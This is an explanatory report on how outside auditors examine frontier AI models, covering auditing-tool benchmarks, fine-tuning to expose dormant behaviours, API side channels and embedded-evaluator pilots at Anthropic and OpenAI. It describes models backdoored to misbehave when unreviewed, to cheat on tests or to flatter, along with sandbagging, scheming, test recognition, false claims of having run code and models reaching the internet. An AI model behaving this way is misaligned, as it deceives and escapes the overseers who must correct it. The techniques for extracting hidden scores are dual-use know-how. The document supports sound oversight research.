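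With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools only changed how the agent prompted the target model. In one, a helper model wrote the openings of many varied texts, and the target continued them outside the usual chat format. This raised success to 58.0%. Another tool had the target write the user's side of a conversation, and raised success to 53.2%. The second tool exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, because the users the model invented kept saying they worked there.

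White-box tools did less well, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. One tool altered the activations to make the model more honest, but the model then often reported faults it didn't have, which misled the agent.

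A tool could also find useful evidence that the agent did not use well. In a model that secretly cheated on programming tests, sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can label, pointed to programming contests. The agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available in late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of such clues.

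A remote auditor may not even have the black-box tools that did best. To make a model continue plain text or write the user's next message, she has to control the markers that separate the turns of a conversation. If the API adds these markers itself, her results would be closer to the 35.5%. Providers could give auditors control of the markers without revealing any weights.

### When the model's own explanation is enough

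White-box tools may sometimes appear to succeed because nobody asked the model good questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by deciding what each model would say about itself. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed features. When asked for a reason, a third of the models gave the true rule and a third confidently gave a false one. The remaining third had no training in giving reasons.

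An AI agent saw ten decisions by each model and had to predict others. Without further help, it was right about 75% of the time for models that gave no reasons. The best white-box tool, which uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to a decision, raised this to 79.7%. For truthful models, reading their reasons gave higher accuracy, at 81.8%. For deceptive models, reading the reasons lowered accuracy to 73.1%, while the gradient tool still helped. Three other kinds of white-box tool did not reliably help with any of the three groups.

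Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such tool can add. For an ideal auditor, who makes the best possible use of all she knows,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

where I is the information that the tool gives about the model's next decision, beyond what her queries and the model's explanation already tell her. Take I = 0.02, in units in which a fair coin toss carries about 0.69. The tool can then raise her accuracy by at most ten percentage points. If she could have learned everything from the answers, I is zero and so is the gain. A real auditor might gain more than the limit, because a tool can also draw her attention to something she had overlooked.

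The gradient tool helped most when queries were scarce. With three examples instead of ten, the lead of the agent with the tool over the agent without tools grew to about ten percentage points for models that gave no reasons or false ones. This fits the clinical studies, where the auditor had as many queries as it could use and access to the weights added almost nothing. Access to the inside helps an auditor more under a tight rate limit than when it can query freely.

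A weakness of all these experiments is that the training that plants a behaviour can damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that they had become worse at ordinary conversation. They retrained the models by a method that compares better and worse answers. The logit lens, a tool that reads a model's provisional answer partway through its layers, improved most at revealing the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but damage to the models may explain part of the tool's poor result.

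Tests on planted behaviours can also overstate how well an audit would find natural ones, because narrow training can leave obvious traces that make a planted behaviour easier to find. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it remains unclear whether the benefits measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

### Fine-tuning to find dormant behaviour

Casper and colleagues worry most about failures that appear only in circumstances the auditor has not thought of, and few of these studies address them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses them with a method that relies on the idea that a model which already behaves badly in some hidden situation needs less training to behave badly everywhere.

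The auditor chooses a behaviour to look for and collects a few hundred blatant examples of it. She trains the model on them while letting only a fraction p of the adjustable weights change, and then repeats the training with all of them free to change. The comparison is

R = e(p) / e(1)

where e measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour after each round. If R is high for this model and low for similar models, or high for this behaviour and low for others, the model probably had the behaviour already. The choice of p matters. If it is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour.

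Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. One model, in that case, stopped warning users about clear dangers. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish these models from well-behaved ones. Partial fine-tuning distinguished all five, although none of the fine-tuning examples included the trigger.

The method also worked on natural behaviour. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes says that it has run code when it had no way to. When 5% of the adjustable weights could change, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. Other researchers had searched extensively for ways to provoke the last two behaviours and found none.

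That search had already found the false claims about code, so prompts alone could reveal them with more effort. The auditor also has to name the behaviour she suspects, though she doesn't need to know its trigger. Nobody had designed these behaviours to withstand such training, though a dishonest developer might. Kane and colleagues say they have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that access beyond queries can expose a dormant behaviour. The auditor would not need a copy of the weights, because a provider could offer partial fine-tuning through an API, but the provider would see her examples and know what she was looking for.

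### The case for examining how a model was trained

Apollo Research (2026) concludes that evaluation awareness strengthens the case for deeper access, and that outside evaluators need white-box access, among other things. Researchers looked inside Anthropic's Mythos and found that it recognised tests without writing that it did. But the sandbagging game showed that evaluators can have internal evidence of deception and still be unable to tell it from a false alarm.

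Apollo Research also argues that testing the finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it. A model may have shown its aims openly before it learned to hide them, so Apollo proposes that outsiders examine the later stages of training. They would look at earlier versions of the model, the training tasks, the model's attempts at them and how training rewarded those attempts, and ask how the developer responded to warning signs.

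Apollo Research plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. *AuditBench* offers indirect support for it. Sheshadri and colleagues planted some behaviours by training models on documents that described them, and others by training on sample conversations. The text-continuation tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the first kind and helped much less with the second. An auditor who knew how a model was trained would have a better idea of which tool to use.

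The developer supplies the records and could leave some out. An evaluator would need a way to check that they are complete, which may be easier for someone embedded in the company than for someone who is sent the files.

### What an API reveals without meaning to

An auditor without special access may still learn something from the details returned with each answer. Log probabilities are the most useful, and providers differ in how many they return. In the March 2025 survey by Cai and colleagues, Google's Vertex AI, Hugging Face and Anyscale returned them for five tokens at each position and Cohere for one, while Anthropic, Mistral and Nebius returned none. OpenAI's limit was 20, both then and in late 2026.

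Even from a short list of the most likely tokens and their log probabilities, an auditor can sometimes work out the scores of all the other tokens. Some APIs let customers add a bias to a token's score, for instance to discourage a word. Suppose Heron 2 is about to answer "Bom", and an auditor wants the score of a token too unlikely to appear in the list. She adds 10 to its score, which brings it into the list, and sees that its log probability is now 2 higher than that of "Bom". Its real score relative to "Bom" is therefore 2 − 10 = −8, which means it was about 3,000 times less likely. If the list has 20 places, she can measure 19 tokens per query while keeping "Bom" in view. She would need about 5,300 queries to get the scores of all the tokens in a 100,000-token vocabulary.

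The full scores reveal part of the model's architecture. In its last step, a typical language model computes each token's score as a weighted sum of the same d internal numbers. If d were 2 and there were three tokens, the three scores, plotted as a point, would lie on the same plane for every prompt. An auditor can collect the scores from many prompts and count how many independent directions they vary in. The count stops rising at d, the model's width. For a width of 1,024, the auditor would need slightly more than 1,024 prompts and as many tokens, or about 55,000 queries, plus some allowance for rounding errors.

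A competitor could use a model's full scores to learn its width, which the developer had kept secret. An auditor could use the width to check which model a service runs, since a smaller substitute would usually have a different one. Carlini and colleagues, among others, showed in 2024 that customers could reconstruct the full scores using the bias setting. Cai and colleagues report that several major providers then removed or restricted the setting. This protected the developers' secrets but also made it harder for auditors to check which model a service runs.

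Response times can also reveal information. A service that stores its work on a prompt can start answering sooner when another request begins with the same text. If an auditor sends a long, unusual text from one account and then gets a faster start when sending it from another, the two accounts probably share a store. In that case, a customer could use timing to find out whether someone else had sent a particular document. A provider can prevent this by giving each customer a separate store.

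Such timing measurements are noisy because response time also depends on how busy the servers are and how the provider has set them up. In one test by Cai and colleagues, switching on a chip's protected mode delayed the first token by 6 to 11 milliseconds. An auditor can reduce the noise by averaging over many requests, but the provider never promised to supply this signal, and an update could remove it during the audit.

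## How outsiders are given more than queries

From log probabilities and response times, an auditor learns only what a provider happens to reveal. To learn more, she needs the developer's consent or a law that forces the developer to cooperate. Outside evaluators have usually had a few days with a model shortly before its release. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let some evaluators work inside their companies, and a dispute soon followed over how much the evaluators could see.

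*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to the model, information about it and time to study it as separate things a developer can grant. Generous access is of little use without enough time to use it. Apollo Research and AISI, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Six arrangements

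The table runs from the least access to the most.

| Arrangement | What the auditor can do | What the developer risks | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Query the released service, with its safeguards on | Little more than with any customer | Auditor, within the terms of service |
| Research API | Query a model before release, often with safeguards off and its reasoning visible | Misuse of an unprotected model | Both, under a contract |
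| De facto white-box interface | Study activations and gradients, and fine-tune, without copying the weights | Leaks about the architecture and the weak points of safeguards | Both, under a contract |
| Tests that the developer runs | Get results from models or data she never handles | Running an outsider's code on its own machines | Auditor, but only for what the developer returns |
| Secure room on site | Read code, documents and data on the company's equipment | Secrets that she can remember | Both, under a confidentiality agreement |
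| Embedded evaluator | Use internal tools and records, and talk to staff | All of the above, and unwelcome findings about the company itself | Evaluator writes; developer can require redactions |

An auditor doesn't need permission to use a public API, but can start only after release, when any harm may already have begun. Safeguards can also hide what the model can do.

Through a research API, a developer can give an evaluator a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not learned to refuse, and switch off the classifiers. The evaluator can then measure the worst the model can do. She can also measure how much protection the classifiers add by switching them back on.

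A malicious evaluator could use a model with reduced safeguards to plan a cyberattack, and honest evaluators can have accidents. OpenAI has reported that its models reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests run with reduced safeguards by two outside evaluators, AISI and Irregular. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access so that the agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. Irregular, a cybersecurity testing company, had meant to keep its tests offline.

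These arrangements do not have to involve much secrecy. In early 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, tested the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read their raw reasoning. METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the cases the report points out. OpenAI has also published information about the confidentiality and publication terms it agrees with outside testers.

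Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators need to see inside a model to uncover latent risks, as a de facto white-box interface allows, and that remote evaluations must protect the evaluators as well as the model. Evaluators need protection because a developer that saw their test questions could train the model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this two-sided problem mutual privacy. Secure hardware could in principle run the tests while keeping both the tests and the model secret. Charnock and colleagues think such tools will probably have to become more efficient and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale.

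An evaluator can also send tests for the developer to run. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes this for checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training. The developer runs a fixed set of tests on each checkpoint and returns the transcripts. The evaluator can't follow up on a suspicious answer, so Apollo considers direct API access to the checkpoints more useful. But developers could start running outside tests immediately. Apollo suggests that they first use AI coding agents to check the evaluator's code.

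The same approach can cover training data. The evaluator writes instructions for a grading model, such as to look for transcripts in which the model being evaluated behaves well only to avoid being retrained, and the developer reports the scores. Good instructions take several rounds of revision, and revising them is hard without seeing examples. Apollo suggests showing the evaluator only the examples that score highest or that graders disagree on most. The evaluator still has to trust that the developer ran the right test on the right data, unless the developer supplies a cryptographic proof.

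A secure room protects training data better than it protects algorithms. A training dataset is valuable mainly in bulk, so the developer can keep it on its own machines and limit how much data leaves them. But an evaluator can remember an important detail of an algorithm after leaving the room. Developers usually guard against this with a confidentiality agreement, which lets them seek penalties for a leak but can't make the information secret again.

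### Why developers limit access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. The company presents evaluators as the solution, since they can see the information and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks.

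Evaluators also bring risks. An evaluator who has studied a company's classifiers knows how to get past them, and her notes would be valuable to an attacker. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works with several companies could unintentionally pass know-how between them. This concern is practical because METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Apollo points out that other industries manage similar risks. Financial auditors see results before the markets do, and chip factories handle the designs of competing customers. The comparison is encouraging, but a company's accounts are much less sensitive once published, while a training method can stay valuable long after an audit. The law also requires many companies to hire a financial auditor, whereas an AI evaluator usually works at the invitation of the company hosting the model and may lose access by displeasing it.

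To limit the risk, Apollo suggests that developers first practise on an old training run, whose secrets are worth less, or share only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. It also expects assessments of training to cause fewer delays than tests of a finished model, since they can take place while training continues. The assessments would still take up the developer's staff time.

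### What the law can compel

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model if the provider's documents are not enough to show whether it complies with the Act. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks across the Union, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

For such an evaluation, the Commission may request access to the model through an API or other suitable technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to do the work. It must give its reasons and a deadline. A provider that fails to give access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these powers.

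The article mentions source code but not weights. The Commission could argue that "other technical means" covers weights, and a provider could reply that API access is enough. The article also gives no rights to a university or consumer group that wants to examine a model on its own initiative.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice accept a broader duty. They agree to have independent outsiders evaluate the systemic risks of their most capable models, with exceptions for a model that is as safe as an earlier one and for cases where a proper search finds no qualified evaluator. The code calls for "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues criticise as vague. It may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and they propose a level of access for each:

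| Standard in the code | Proposed access | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Black-box, with minimal information | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| State of the art | Grey-box, with substantial information | A large jump in capability |
| More innovative | White-box, with comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

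On this reading, a company could meet the code's lowest standard by allowing queries and little else. The levels are the researchers' proposal and do not bind the Commission.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by reporting that it used none. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists both this law and the EU code among the rules it is meant to satisfy. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was due to take effect in January 2027.

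At the federal level, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. In 2026 both made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge while giving its partners much less access than its own staff have.

### The September pledges

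The companies' individual promises, made after news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face, were stronger. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic first pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators.

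On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for outside evaluations, released an open letter on how to make such arrangements credible. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for the following:

1. Evaluators have full editorial control and no significant other business with the company, and their pay does not depend on what they find.
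2. Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them report their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can describe their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property and security, and only within a time limit.
4. Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.
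5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

OpenAI published its own list four days later. It named four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it mainly protects the company if the finding is that managers ignored a warning.

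Brookings, a Washington think tank, responded to the pledges on September 24 with *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which discusses how to make the results of this access useful. An evaluator may see something and not know what it means, as happened in the sandbagging game. Even if she interprets it correctly, other people need some way to check her work. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

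### Why testing the final version may be too late

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 29, 2026), Apollo Research argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Developers use new models internally, often long before release. A misaligned model could use that time to interfere with its successor's training or run copies of itself without permission.

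Apollo also argues that many risks depend on the company as much as on the model. An outsider with only API access cannot tell whether the developer monitors every internal use of a model, or what its staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.

The way developers respond to warning signs can hide a problem. If staff notice alarming reasoning during training, they might add examples of more acceptable reasoning. This may be a good fix, but if they do it every time something alarming appears, they may train the model to produce reasoning that looks harmless. Testing the final model would not reveal this history, so Apollo wants developers to record what they saw and how they responded, and to let outsiders review the record.

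The argument about training depends on whether scheming is easier to detect during training than afterwards. Apollo thinks this is likely but is "very uncertain", and acknowledges that a model might hide its aims throughout. The argument about internal use does not depend on this, because if a model can do damage before release, even a reliable test just before release comes too late to prevent it.

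### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access. EconoTimes reported that six METR employees were working at the company's offices on its equipment and could use internal tools. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. It was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

The first major result shows that an evaluator can learn a lot from evidence it cannot share. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. NPR later reported that the assessment's account of a significant speed-up had worried people in the field. But the evaluators disclose in the assessment that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.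 Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk and could reveal that redactions had affected the evidence. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of what the missing evidence showed. This matters more than usual because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it. Other experts, who can't see the evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

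Anthropic's reason for the redactions may well be compatible with the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, which allow companies to protect intellectual property. An evaluator could therefore have excellent access on terms the forum accepts while the public sees little of the evidence.

### Four evaluators at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, including Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability.

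| Evaluator | What it examines | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, and contact with researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
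| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests |
| Goodfire | Problems that appear inside a model during training | The model's internals, which it analyses with its own software |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of Transluce's pilot. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve each member of the team. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

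The terms also prevent Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, this restriction covers the models that outsiders most need to know about. The committee will receive the full report, so someone other than the company's managers will see those results, but the public won't. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

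Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six people work at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This rule prevents an employee's mistake or gossip from becoming a published finding, but it also gives OpenAI influence over how outsiders can use the most candid evidence.

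NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

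OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This partly answers the complaint, but an employee who wants to report a problem quietly probably won't if the company has to know about the conversation first.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but helping a developer debug its model is a different job from telling the public whether the model is safe.

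Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers all four organisations good choices, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI says the programme fulfils its commitments under the White House Accord, which he finds plausible. The Accord requires much less than Altman pledged.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had earlier judged the terms too weak for the pilot to count as a credible embedded evaluation. Nightingale's researchers warned that such limited access might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion.

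OpenAI rejected Meinke's account. Mark Chen, its head of research, called it a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Chen also said the company was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while discussions continued.

Chen's use of "initial" suggests OpenAI may have intended to widen access later. But the November announcement had promised several models and checkpoints, along with monitoring records, for the first stage of the pilot. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI was offering less than it had announced for that stage.

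The scope determines what Apollo can conclude. Apollo planned to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Records from one part of one model's training could provide some evidence about the first claim, but they could not show what other models had done while OpenAI's staff were using them.

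On December 5, Faisal reported that the two organisations were still negotiating. Apollo kept the right to describe any limits on its work, so its reports should at least show which of the four claims it could test.
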